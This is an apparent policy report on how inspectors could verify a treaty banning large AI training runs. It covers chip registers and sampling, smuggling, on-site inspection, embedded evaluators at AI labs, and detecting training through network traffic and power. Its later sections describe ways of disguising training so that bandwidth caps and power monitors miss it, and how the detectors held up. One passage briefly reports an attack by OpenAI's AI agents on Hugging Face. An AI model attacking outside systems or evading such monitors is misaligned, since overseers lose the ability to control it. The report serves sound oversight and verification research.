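Huawei's AI chip output depends partly on stockpiled and smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI thinks that if Huawei had only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. For now, tracking every foreign memory stack would therefore limit what China could make in secret, though this limit should weaken as Chinese memory production grows towards 2030. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for leading AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. If they are right, the greater danger is that a known Chinese factory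 makes more chips than it reports.

The draft restricts chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but selling the machines that make them would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council. A chip is useful for a few years, but a country that imported enough machines for a factory and then left the treaty could keep making chips for much longer. The council could also cap annual production to stop governments from stockpiling.

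### How many chips to check

An inspector who visits a site with 100,000 declared chips can't examine them all closely. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the same problem with nuclear material, so its inspectors count every item but measure only a random sample. A site fails if any item in the sample proves false.

Let N be the number of declared chips, d the number that are missing or fake, and n the number that the inspector checks. Any particular missing chip has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample. The chance that all d of them stay out is therefore about (1 − n/N)ᵈ. If the inspector will accept a chance β of overlooking the loss, the required sample is:

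n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

*IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training guide, gives the example of a power station with 100 fuel assemblies. A cheat would need material from 15 of them to obtain what the IAEA calls a significant quantity, roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors need to measure only 5 assemblies for a 50% chance of detection.

The table shows the formula's results for a site with 100,000 chips and a 5% chance of missing the loss. The times again assume H100s, 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation.

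| Chips missing | Time they would need for 10²⁴ FLOP | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 30 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | 299 |
| 130 | 90 days | 2,280 |
| 16 | 2 years | 17,000 |

The formula is an approximation, as Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, but it is a good one here. For 299 checks and 1,000 missing chips, the exact chance of failing to detect the loss is 4.9%.

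Large thefts are easy to catch, but catching small ones takes far more inspection time. If each check took five minutes, one inspector could check 299 chips in about 25 hours, while checking 17,000 would take over 1,400 hours. Chips usually sit eight to a server, so a random 17% of them would be spread over about 78% of the building's servers, and staff would have to open all of those.

An inspectorate therefore has to decide how large a loss it must catch, as the IAEA does when it defines a significant quantity. The 90-day update is one reasonable basis, because about 130 H100s could finish a run at the prohibition threshold between two updates. To catch a loss of 130 chips, inspectors would have to check about 2,300 chips every quarter at each site of this size. They could also accept a lower chance of detection. The IAEA aims for 90% for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, but only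 50% for material that needs more processing before anyone can use it in a bomb. At 50%, inspectors would have to check about 4,200 chips to catch a loss of 16.

The required sample also grows with the inventory. Detecting that 1,000 chips are missing from an inventory of a million takes about 3,000 checks, ten times as many as for an inventory of 100,000.

A cheat might try to take a few chips from each of many sites. Nuclear inspectors worry about a similar tactic. In the model uranium plant in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021), the safest plan for a thief is to combine material from two groups of containers, which inspectors have only an 11.2% chance of detecting. Much of the difficulty there comes from measurement error, which can hide the removal of a little material from each container. Chips don't pose this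 problem because each one is either present or missing. If inspectors check the same fraction of chips everywhere, taking 100 from each of ten sites is just as risky as taking 1,000 from one. But a government could take chips from wherever inspectors check least. The MIRI draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military ones, so those sites would need some other check to compensate.

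All these figures assume that inspectors recognise every fake they check. If they missed half of them, they would need about twice as many checks. A sample drawn from the register, however large, cannot reveal a chip that was never on it.

### Counting by hand and locating by signal

The fakes can be elaborate. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, non-working replicas with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers allegedly took the place of servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

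Inspectors therefore need to do more than read serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing that the equipment works and checking the labels for signs of tampering. A stronger test, which an empty box with a label would fail, uses a secret key that the manufacturer stores in each advanced chip. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records.

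The same key makes it possible to check a chip's location remotely. A landmark, which is a computer at a known location, sends the chip the random number and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers this harder to fake than a GPS position reported by the chip's owner. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

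This method was designed for export controls, where officials want to know whether a chip has left a country such as Malaysia, but inspectors enforcing a ban need to know whether it has left a particular building. An uncertainty of one millisecond in the round-trip time corresponds to about 100 kilometres, so inspectors could not use a distant landmark to tell a declared site from a warehouse across town. Landmarks inside each declared site would help, though small variations in how quickly chips reply would still make the result less precise. The chips also have to be switched on and connected, so inspectors could not use this method to check them in transit or in storage.

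Physical inspection is ready now, and Avellar and Grunewald rate it as established and highly effective. They rate timing checks as highly effective but new, and think governments could introduce them in about a year. Engineers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own for newer chips. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on locating chips through mobile networks, notes that Nvidia's optional software only reports a location and leaves any response to someone else.

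The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, has publicly called the tracking requirements in a proposed US law, the Chip Security Act, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

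A government is also harder to stop than a smuggler. A state that holds the chips can take them apart in a laboratory, and if it extracts a chip's key, another computer can answer in the chip's place. Scher and colleagues expect it to take another two to five years to develop chip security that could withstand a capable state. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) likewise expect that states will be able to get around on-chip checks until much more research is done. An early treaty would have to rely on inspectors counting chips, with timing checks as a cheap way to decide where to send the inspectors.

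The visits have to be unpredictable. The Chip Security Act would accept "periodic" audits as one way to comply, but *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that owners who know the date can move incriminating equipment beforehand.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest another surprise check, in which officials pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy. This saves the inspectors a journey, and the deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from abroad in time. MIRI's draft treaty would need an exception for these checks, since it requires 14 days' notice before a registered chip moves.

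### Chips sold before tracking began

The largest error in the register would come from chips that companies sold before anyone was required to track them. The best-studied case is smuggling to China, where US export controls have restricted sales of advanced chips since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total AI computing power.

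Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90% of that total. In one, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave 700,000.

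The two results are close, but both rely heavily on press reports, and some of the same chips may appear in both. The main unknown is the share of smuggling that comes to light, which Epoch AI puts anywhere from 10% to 80%. Other evidence at least supports the scale of the results. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces and calculated that these implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it considered the data unreliable.

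The Chinese government may know about smuggled chips, since it does not forbid their sale. If it joined a treaty, it could order the owners to declare their chips like everyone else. But Washington could not check those declarations against sales records, which might still list the chips as being in Malaysia. If Beijing declared 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, that would match the best estimate, but if the true number were 1.6 million, the register would be missing 940,000.

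China would have similar doubts about chips elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to identify most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Some of these may be smuggled chips, so the two estimates should not be added. The total is also uncertain by about that much. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a single bookkeeping error that had inflated its count by around a million H100-equivalents.

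Most of those chips probably belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has asked about them, but a secret cluster with just 1% of the chips would be enough to complete a banned training run quickly.

Waiting for the old chips to wear out would not help much. At the supercomputing centre's replacement rate of 0.45% a year, a stock of 660,000 would shrink by about 3,000 chips a year. Owners normally discard chips long before they fail because better ones become available, but the MIRI draft also restricts the design of better chips, so old ones would stay useful for longer.

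Governments could reduce the error by starting to register chips before they agree on a treaty, as Scher and colleagues recommend. The Chip Security Act would be a limited start, since it covers only chips that leave the United States. China would learn nothing from it about the much larger number that stay in the US.

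## Routine inspection of a declared data centre

A chip can stay where the register lists it and still be used in a forbidden run. Inspectors therefore have to monitor declared sites as well as count what is in them. Nobody has inspected a data centre for this purpose, and the MIRI draft leaves much of the detail to annexes that do not exist yet. An inspectorate would have to fill the gaps with methods that inspectors already use for nuclear material, chemical weapons and missiles.

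### From the gate to the report

Inspection starts before anyone visits the site. In nuclear safeguards, the operator of a plant sends the IAEA the plant's design, and inspectors then walk through the building with the plans, looking for doors, pipes and rooms that the plans leave out. They repeat the check on later visits because operators alter their buildings. Scher and colleagues point to a similar step in START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, under which the two sides exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their declared arms.

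The plans of a data centre would cover its halls, doors, power feeds, cooling plant and data cables. Inspectors could quickly check the declared number of chips against the site's power supply. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips need roughly 130 megawatts, or perhaps 150 with cooling. If the substation can supply 300 megawatts, the owner would have to explain what the rest is for. It may well be for a planned extension, in which case inspectors would look at the empty hall and check it again later.

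Surprise matters more here than at a nuclear plant. Developers save their progress regularly during training, so an operator who hears that inspectors are at the gate can stop a forbidden run within minutes, load a permitted job and resume the run after they leave. American rules for nuclear power stations offer a useful precedent by forbidding staff to tell their colleagues that a government inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The MIRI draft suggests that teams should be able to reach any cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. That is quick for arms control, but 100,000 H100s could finish four training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time.

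**Seals.** Once inspectors have counted the chips, seals can save them from counting again. An IAEA seal makes it hard to open a container without leaving a trace, though it doesn't stop anyone from opening it. One common type is a metal cap that encloses the ends of a wire. The agency photographs the random scratches inside the cap before use and checks them against the photographs when an inspector brings the cap back, which shows whether someone has swapped it.

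Seals work best on equipment that stays shut. A reactor often runs for a year or more between refuellings, but technicians open server racks all the time. Even at the American supercomputing centre's low replacement rate of 0.45% a year, staff at a site with 100,000 chips would replace more than one chip a day, and they also have to repair cables, power supplies and pumps. Inspectors would do better to seal stored chips, unused network ports and switched-off racks, and to accompany technicians who open live ones.

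IAEA cameras take pictures at set intervals and store them in tamper-indicating cases, so an inspector can review what happened between visits. In a data centre, they would cover the doors, loading docks and aisles. The pictures could show someone removing a server, but not whether someone had started a forbidden training run.

Under the INF treaty, inspectors checked for banned missiles by watching factory gates. Up to 30 Americans at a time lived beside the Soviet plant at Votkinsk, and as many Soviet inspectors lived near a plant in Utah. Votkinsk went on making other missiles, and the Americans did not need to enter its workshops to check that the banned type was not coming out. A data centre is easier to guard than a factory because little hardware leaves it. Guards at the gate can keep the chips in, but they can't stop a finished model from leaving by cable. A model with 100 billion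 parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which a 25-gigabit-per-second line can carry in about a minute.

Each side also has to trust the equipment. The host may suspect that an inspector's camera is being used to spy, while the inspector may suspect that the host has tampered with it. Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet any device that intercepts data between chips. To build trust, the inspectorate could bring several identical devices and let the host choose at random which to install and which to take apart.

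Inspectors would then compare what the chips did with what the owner declared. At 50% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations a day. Suppose the declared jobs for one day add up to 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The difference of 2.6 × 10²⁴ might be idle time or an undeclared training run at more than twice the prohibition threshold.

The ledger has to be very accurate, and more so the longer the period it covers. At this site, 10²⁴ FLOP is about 12% of the computing capacity for a day, 1.7% for a week and 0.13% for 90 days. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem at reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent fuel. If a plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its books can be out by 80 kilograms, ten times the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms. The agency can't rely on bookkeeping alone, so it also uses cameras, sensors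 and inspectors who stay while the plant runs. A data centre would need hourly accounts and some independent evidence of what the chips are doing, which is a technical problem in its own right.

Under the draft, inspectors of a run in the monitored band read its training code and data on site or through a secure system. The host supervises them and logs what they open. They may not take storage devices or data out of the building. If they don't get enough access, the inspectorate can refuse the run. Developers often adjust runs in progress, so the inspectorate would approve a set of small changes in advance, and the developer would report each one when making it.

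The draft also obliges governments to hand over checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model, whenever the inspectorate asks. This is a much larger concession than letting someone read code under supervision, because anyone who stole a checkpoint of a finished model would have the model itself and would not need to train one.

**Interviews.** Operators know things that cameras don't record, such as why a hall was busy on a night when the log lists maintenance. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff, but representatives of the host government may be present. Their presence discourages candour, but interviews can still be useful because two technicians may give different accounts of the same night. Baker and colleagues rate interviews and whistleblower programmes as simple methods that are well supported by precedent and need little preparation. They are less sure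 how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal or practised at lying they are.

**Managed access.** The Convention also has rules for showing inspectors a place without showing them everything in it. In a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. It must then make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in some other way. Most of these measures would work in a data centre, where a company could cover the labels on an unreleased server and let inspectors choose which racks to open. But logging off the computers would hide the activity that inspectors had come to check.

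Chemical weapons inspectors go through their preliminary findings with the host before they leave, then complete a factual report within ten days, to which the host can attach comments. The same arrangement would suit routine visits to data centres, as long as inspectors raise the alarm about a suspicious training run without waiting for the report. Judging whether an irregularity amounts to a breach is a separate task from writing the report.

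### How often to inspect

The IAEA bases its inspection intervals on how quickly a government could turn diverted material into a bomb. This would take about a week or two with plutonium metal and one to three months with plutonium still inside spent fuel. It could take up to a year with low-enriched uranium, which would have to be enriched further. The agency therefore aims to detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

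An operator can switch chips to a forbidden training run by stopping one program and starting another. If the code and data are ready, the breakout time (from the decision to break the ban to the end of the forbidden run) is therefore little more than the length of the run. The table gives that length for sites of different sizes, measured in H100-equivalents, assuming 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation. It also gives the chance that a surprise visit would fall during the run if visits were made at random times and averaged one a month.

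| Chips at the site | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Chance that a visit coincides | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Chance that a visit coincides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | 32% | 16 years | near certain |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4% | 1.6 years | near certain |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 0.4% | 58 days | 85% |
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 0.04% | 5.8 days | 17% |

The chance of catching a training run is 1 − e^(−t/T), where t is the length of the run and T is the average time between visits. This assumes that inspectors recognise the run when they see it and that nobody pauses it before they arrive, so the real chance is lower.

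Monthly visits would therefore give reasonable protection against a run the size of the largest in late 2025, unless the site were enormous, but almost none against a run at the prohibition threshold. Even daily visits would have only an 11% chance of coinciding with a run of 2.8 hours. To enforce that threshold at a large site, inspectors need equipment that records continuously and that the owner can't secretly switch off. They would then visit to check the equipment, follow up odd readings and talk to people. The draft similarly gives inspectors ongoing physical access at first, until engineers can build security features into the chips that do part of the job.

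Inspectors can learn about a run from records even if nobody was there to see it, but they may learn too late to stop it. If sensors flag a forbidden run at once and officials take a day to decide what to do, a site with 100,000 H100s can do 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. In a week, it can do 6 × 10²⁵. Preventing a run at such a site would require someone in the building with the authority to stop the machines. The draft lets the inspectorate order a pause when monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour, but it still relies on the owner to obey.

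Scher and colleagues would still keep the chips rather than destroy them, because people could go on using existing AI models and because they expect good monitoring and a firm response to deter cheats. Gathering the chips into known buildings also makes them easier for other governments to disable. They accept that leaving the chips in place makes breakout faster, and that a country without chips or factories might need a decade or more to build what it needed. The threat of detection and response works well against someone planning a 58-day run but is much weaker against someone who needs three hours. The case for keeping large sites open rests partly on the assumption that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would not be dangerous in itself.

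### Inspectors who live nearby

Keeping inspectors on site continuously has good precedents. Chemical weapons inspectors stayed around the clock while governments destroyed their declared stocks. At American nuclear power stations, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission usually has at least two resident inspectors, who work in an office at the plant and can go almost anywhere in it. The commission generally moves them after seven years at most, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

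The IAEA's spending on nuclear safeguards is one reference point for what inspecting data centres would cost. The agency has lately spent roughly €160 million a year on safeguards from its regular budget. It has fewer than 300 inspectors, and they and their colleagues make around 3,000 field visits a year, which take about 14,000 days. Including laboratories, equipment and headquarters, that comes to more than €500,000 per inspector, or about €11,000 per day in the field.

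The cost of resident inspectors can only be estimated, and it depends heavily on the number of sites. If the world's 20 million or so leading AI chips ended up at an average of 40,000 per site, there would be 500 sites. Suppose each had one American and one Chinese inspector on duty at all times. It takes about five people to fill one post around the clock, so each site would need ten inspectors and the whole system would need 5,000. At the IAEA's cost per inspector, that is about €2.7 billion a year. Using the IAEA's cost per field day instead gives over €12 billion, which is surely too high because resident inspectors don't have to fly in. If inspectors worked one shift a day and alarms covered the other sixteen hours, about 1,700 inspectors would be enough, at around €0.9 billion a year.

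The cost is affordable. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, 20 million chips would cost some $620 billion, and even the highest of these estimates is about 2% of that each year. Under the draft, members of the Executive Council pay the regular budget, which at first means the United States and China. They could recover the cost from site owners, as American regulators do with nuclear plants.

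Recruiting inspectors would be harder. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to restrict. Most inspectors would not need those skills, since counting servers and checking seals takes ordinary technical training. But each large site would need someone who can read training code and notice a forbidden technique. A ban would put many of the people who can do that out of their present jobs, so some might be available to work as inspectors.

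### What outside assessors do at Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest existing practice is voluntary and a few months old. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise after details emerged of an attack by his company's AI agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

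Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave the main argument for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders used to test a model shortly before its public release, but the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Similarly, an inspector who sees only the finished model is too late to prevent a banned training run.

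On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model design. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

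Reviewers with this kind of access can disagree with the company. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. For that review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it described in October. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used this right and whether any finding depended heavily on what was redacted.

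OpenAI's programme is more restricted. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations, each with its own task:

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
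| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site from early December |
| Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. The rule for conversations with employees is stricter. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

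Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the individual staff and decides on each request for further access, though Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce takes no payment. It may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

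In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

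A ban's inspectors would need stronger rights. They could not let a site's owner choose whom they interview or keep their findings about internal models secret, since a forbidden model might never leave the building. An owner's say over individual inspectors is less unusual, because governments can also refuse particular IAEA inspectors. The largest difference is authority. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no power over Anthropic that the company can't take back, and that METR's staff are too few and too close to AI company employees to be an independent check. METR acknowledges the social ties and works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. The commission's seven-year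 rule for nuclear inspectors guards against a milder version of this problem.

In one way, the assessors have a harder job than the inspectors. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because they don't make standard claims about safety that an outsider could prove or disprove. A limit on computation supplies a claim that can be tested. An inspector who has to decide whether a run used more than 10²⁴ FLOP may lack the evidence, but knows what would settle the question. Baker and colleagues caution that even perfect proof of compliance would not show that the limit prevents the harm.

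### Military and intelligence sites

Governments will not want foreigners walking around the data centres of their armed forces and intelligence agencies. IAEA inspections offer little precedent for this, because the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept them only at civilian sites that they offer voluntarily. Other treaties have opened military sites to inspection. Under START I, American and Russian officers inspected each other's missile bases, and the treaty involved hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes no general exception for military sites, and China, which belongs to it, has received its inspectors.

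The MIRI draft's differentiated access should make the treaty easier to sign, but other checks have to make up for what foreign inspectors can't see at military sites. Without entering the secret rooms, inspectors could stand at the gate, as they did at Votkinsk, and check that no unregistered chips enter. They could also meter the electricity from outside the fence, though a base has many other uses for power. Keeping AI chips apart from other computers, as the draft prefers, would also help, because a foreign inspector could then enter the hall with the AI chips without passing the machines that hold military plans. Scher and colleagues treat this separation as desirable but not strictly necessary, since most data centres now mix the two and moving everything would be inconvenient. At a military site, separation seems well worth the inconvenience.

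If a government still refuses, negotiators can limit how many chips it exempts from inspection. With 1,000 uninspected H100s, an army could run existing models for a fair amount of intelligence analysis. It could also finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, though a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 16 years. With 10,000 chips, those times would fall to 28 hours and 19 months. Any exemption large enough to interest a military is therefore also large enough to break the lower limit. Before signing, the two governments would have to decide how much of that risk to accept from each other.

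## Telling forbidden training from permitted work

The MIRI draft lets owners keep using their chips for inference, but chips that are answering customers' questions can switch to training within minutes. Inspectors therefore need to check what the chips are doing, and Article VII of the draft covers this chip-use verification. Reading the owner's code helps only if the chips are running that code, so most research looks for physical differences between training and inference that an inspector can measure.

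### Why training and inference leave different traces

A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers divide each copy among a group of chips, anywhere from a few to a few hundred. The chips within a group exchange data constantly during both training and inference. Training also requires traffic between groups, because each group processes different text and all of them must combine their gradients, the calculations of how each parameter should change, before any can take the next step. Inference does not require this traffic, because each group handles its own users' requests separately.

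Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference between training and inference traffic for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes each, its gradients take up 1.34 terabytes. A group of chips that sends and receives that much every 10 seconds moves nearly 270 gigabytes a second. In inference, a group of 72 chips produces at most about 720,000 tokens a second, or 1.4 megabytes. The training traffic is almost 200,000 times as large. These figures are rough, but the difference would still be obvious if they were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

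Training also makes power use rise and fall in a regular cycle. At each step, all the chips compute together and draw a lot of power, then draw less while they exchange gradients. The cycle usually takes about a second, and at a large site the whole building's power use can rise and fall with it. Chips doing inference don't share a cycle like this, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

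Training also needs more memory per parameter than inference. To run a model, the chips store its parameters, often at two bytes each, and cached data from current conversations. To train it in the usual way, they also store gradients and running averages, which brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 200 gigabytes for inference and 1.6 terabytes for training, before counting cached data or other intermediate results. But an inspector can't rely on total memory use alone, because a busy inference server fills its spare memory with data from conversations.

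### Where reinforcement learning blurs the difference

In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a task, which is inference, and then learns from some of them, which is training. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If a developer trains on one attempt in eight, the chips do 16 operations of writing for every six of learning, so about 73% of the computation is inference. Inference takes an even larger share of the time, because chips usually run further below their rated speed when writing than when training.

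A meter that averages over the whole job would record activity close to that of ordinary inference. Traffic between groups also falls, because they exchange gradients only after generating text for a long time. Another common technique, LoRA, trains only a small fraction of a model's weights (parameters), which also reduces traffic.

Most of the tests so far concern ordinary training, which is the easiest kind to tell apart from permitted work. But the draft's limit on further training of old models is aimed at lighter methods, which have produced much of the recent progress in AI. An inspectorate that is good at detecting the training of new models could still miss improvements to old ones.

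### Capping the bandwidth between chips

If training needs far more traffic between chips than inference does, inspectors can let chips exchange data freely within small groups and restrict traffic between groups. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. Inspectors would need physical access to the cables but not to the owner's code or data.

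Sarbakysh and Moskvin, supervised by MIRI's Aaron Scher, built a small version from two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, joined by a 100-gigabit line. When they trained a model with 8 billion parameters across the two servers, the traffic between them averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes a second. When they used a model to answer text questions, it averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation came closest to training, at around 700 kilobytes a second during bursts, but stayed below their suggested cap of 1 megabyte a second.

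That cap would seriously slow ordinary training. The gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes, so sending them once would take 4.4 hours, and the 400 steps of the test run would take more than ten weeks. But the cap would also slow permitted work, because a model with 100 billion parameters would take 56 hours to load onto the chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest several remedies, such as loading models from a server trusted by the inspectors, which would check which model it is sending.

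They also tried a published training method that needs much less communication. It cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts were still far larger than any in text inference, and the monitoring software flagged them. They warn that better methods of this kind might one day stay under the cap. They did not test reinforcement learning or LoRA, and say the mechanism may not work against either.

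Software that caps network traffic could take an engineering team a couple of weeks to install, so it is attractive to a company that wants to show good faith. It is far too weak for a treaty because it runs on the owner's machines, and the owner could easily falsify the results. The cap would have to be in hardware that the owner can't alter. In 2026, the hardware developer Amodo built a prototype that uses separate network processors to limit the traffic of each tray of chips.

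The MIRI draft's thresholds are also low enough for a single group of chips to cross, and a cap does nothing about training inside a group. At 50% utilisation, 128 H100s would pass the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in 22 hours and could reach the prohibition threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in 91 days. Groups of 16 would take two years to reach the prohibition threshold, but companies often spread a large model over dozens of chips when they serve it to customers. Even if a cap ruled out runs the size of today's largest, inspectors could therefore still need another way to check what each group is doing.

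### Tapping the network

A bandwidth cap limits only how much data passes between chips, while a network tap gives inspectors the data itself. The tap copies what goes into and out of a group of chips, and a separate computer checks whether that data fits the work the owner declared. For inference, the tap might record the questions and answers. Inspectors could then put a few of the same questions to the declared model and check whether the answers match.

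This is much stronger evidence than a traffic count because it could reveal which model is running as well as whether anyone is training. It is also much more intrusive, and both governments would have to trust the device and the cluster that analyses the data.

Hardware developers, including Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo in 2026, have built taps, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin. Methods for analysing the data they collect are less advanced. Baker and colleagues say that verifying from the data passing between chips that a cluster did only the work its owner claims is an open problem. They also think the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware around the chips.

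### Measuring power and heat

Inspectors can measure power at the supply to the whole site or, in far more detail, at each chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), a probe sampled the current of a single Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. The 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Software distinguished training from inference and from other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways. Before each test, they hardened the detector against evasion without using examples of the disguise to be tested. It caught at least 99% of the training for three of the four disguises.

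Fitting probes to 100,000 chips would be a large job. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) instead proposes a single meter on the power supply to a site or rack. The meter would be outside the owner's control and would need to take only two readings a second. The rhythm of real training drifts, because every step waits for the slowest chip and hardware slows down when it overheats or develops faults. The paper therefore uses a method from sonar for following a tone that changes pitch. In simulations, the method recognised at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms 1% of the time.

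They also tried eight ways of hiding a run. Only one defeated the method, and its strongest form hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings. Over a whole day, inspectors would still catch at least 87% of runs disguised this way, while wrongly flagging one innocent run in a thousand. In small experiments, a developer using this disguise needed 93% to 267% more computation to get an equally good model.

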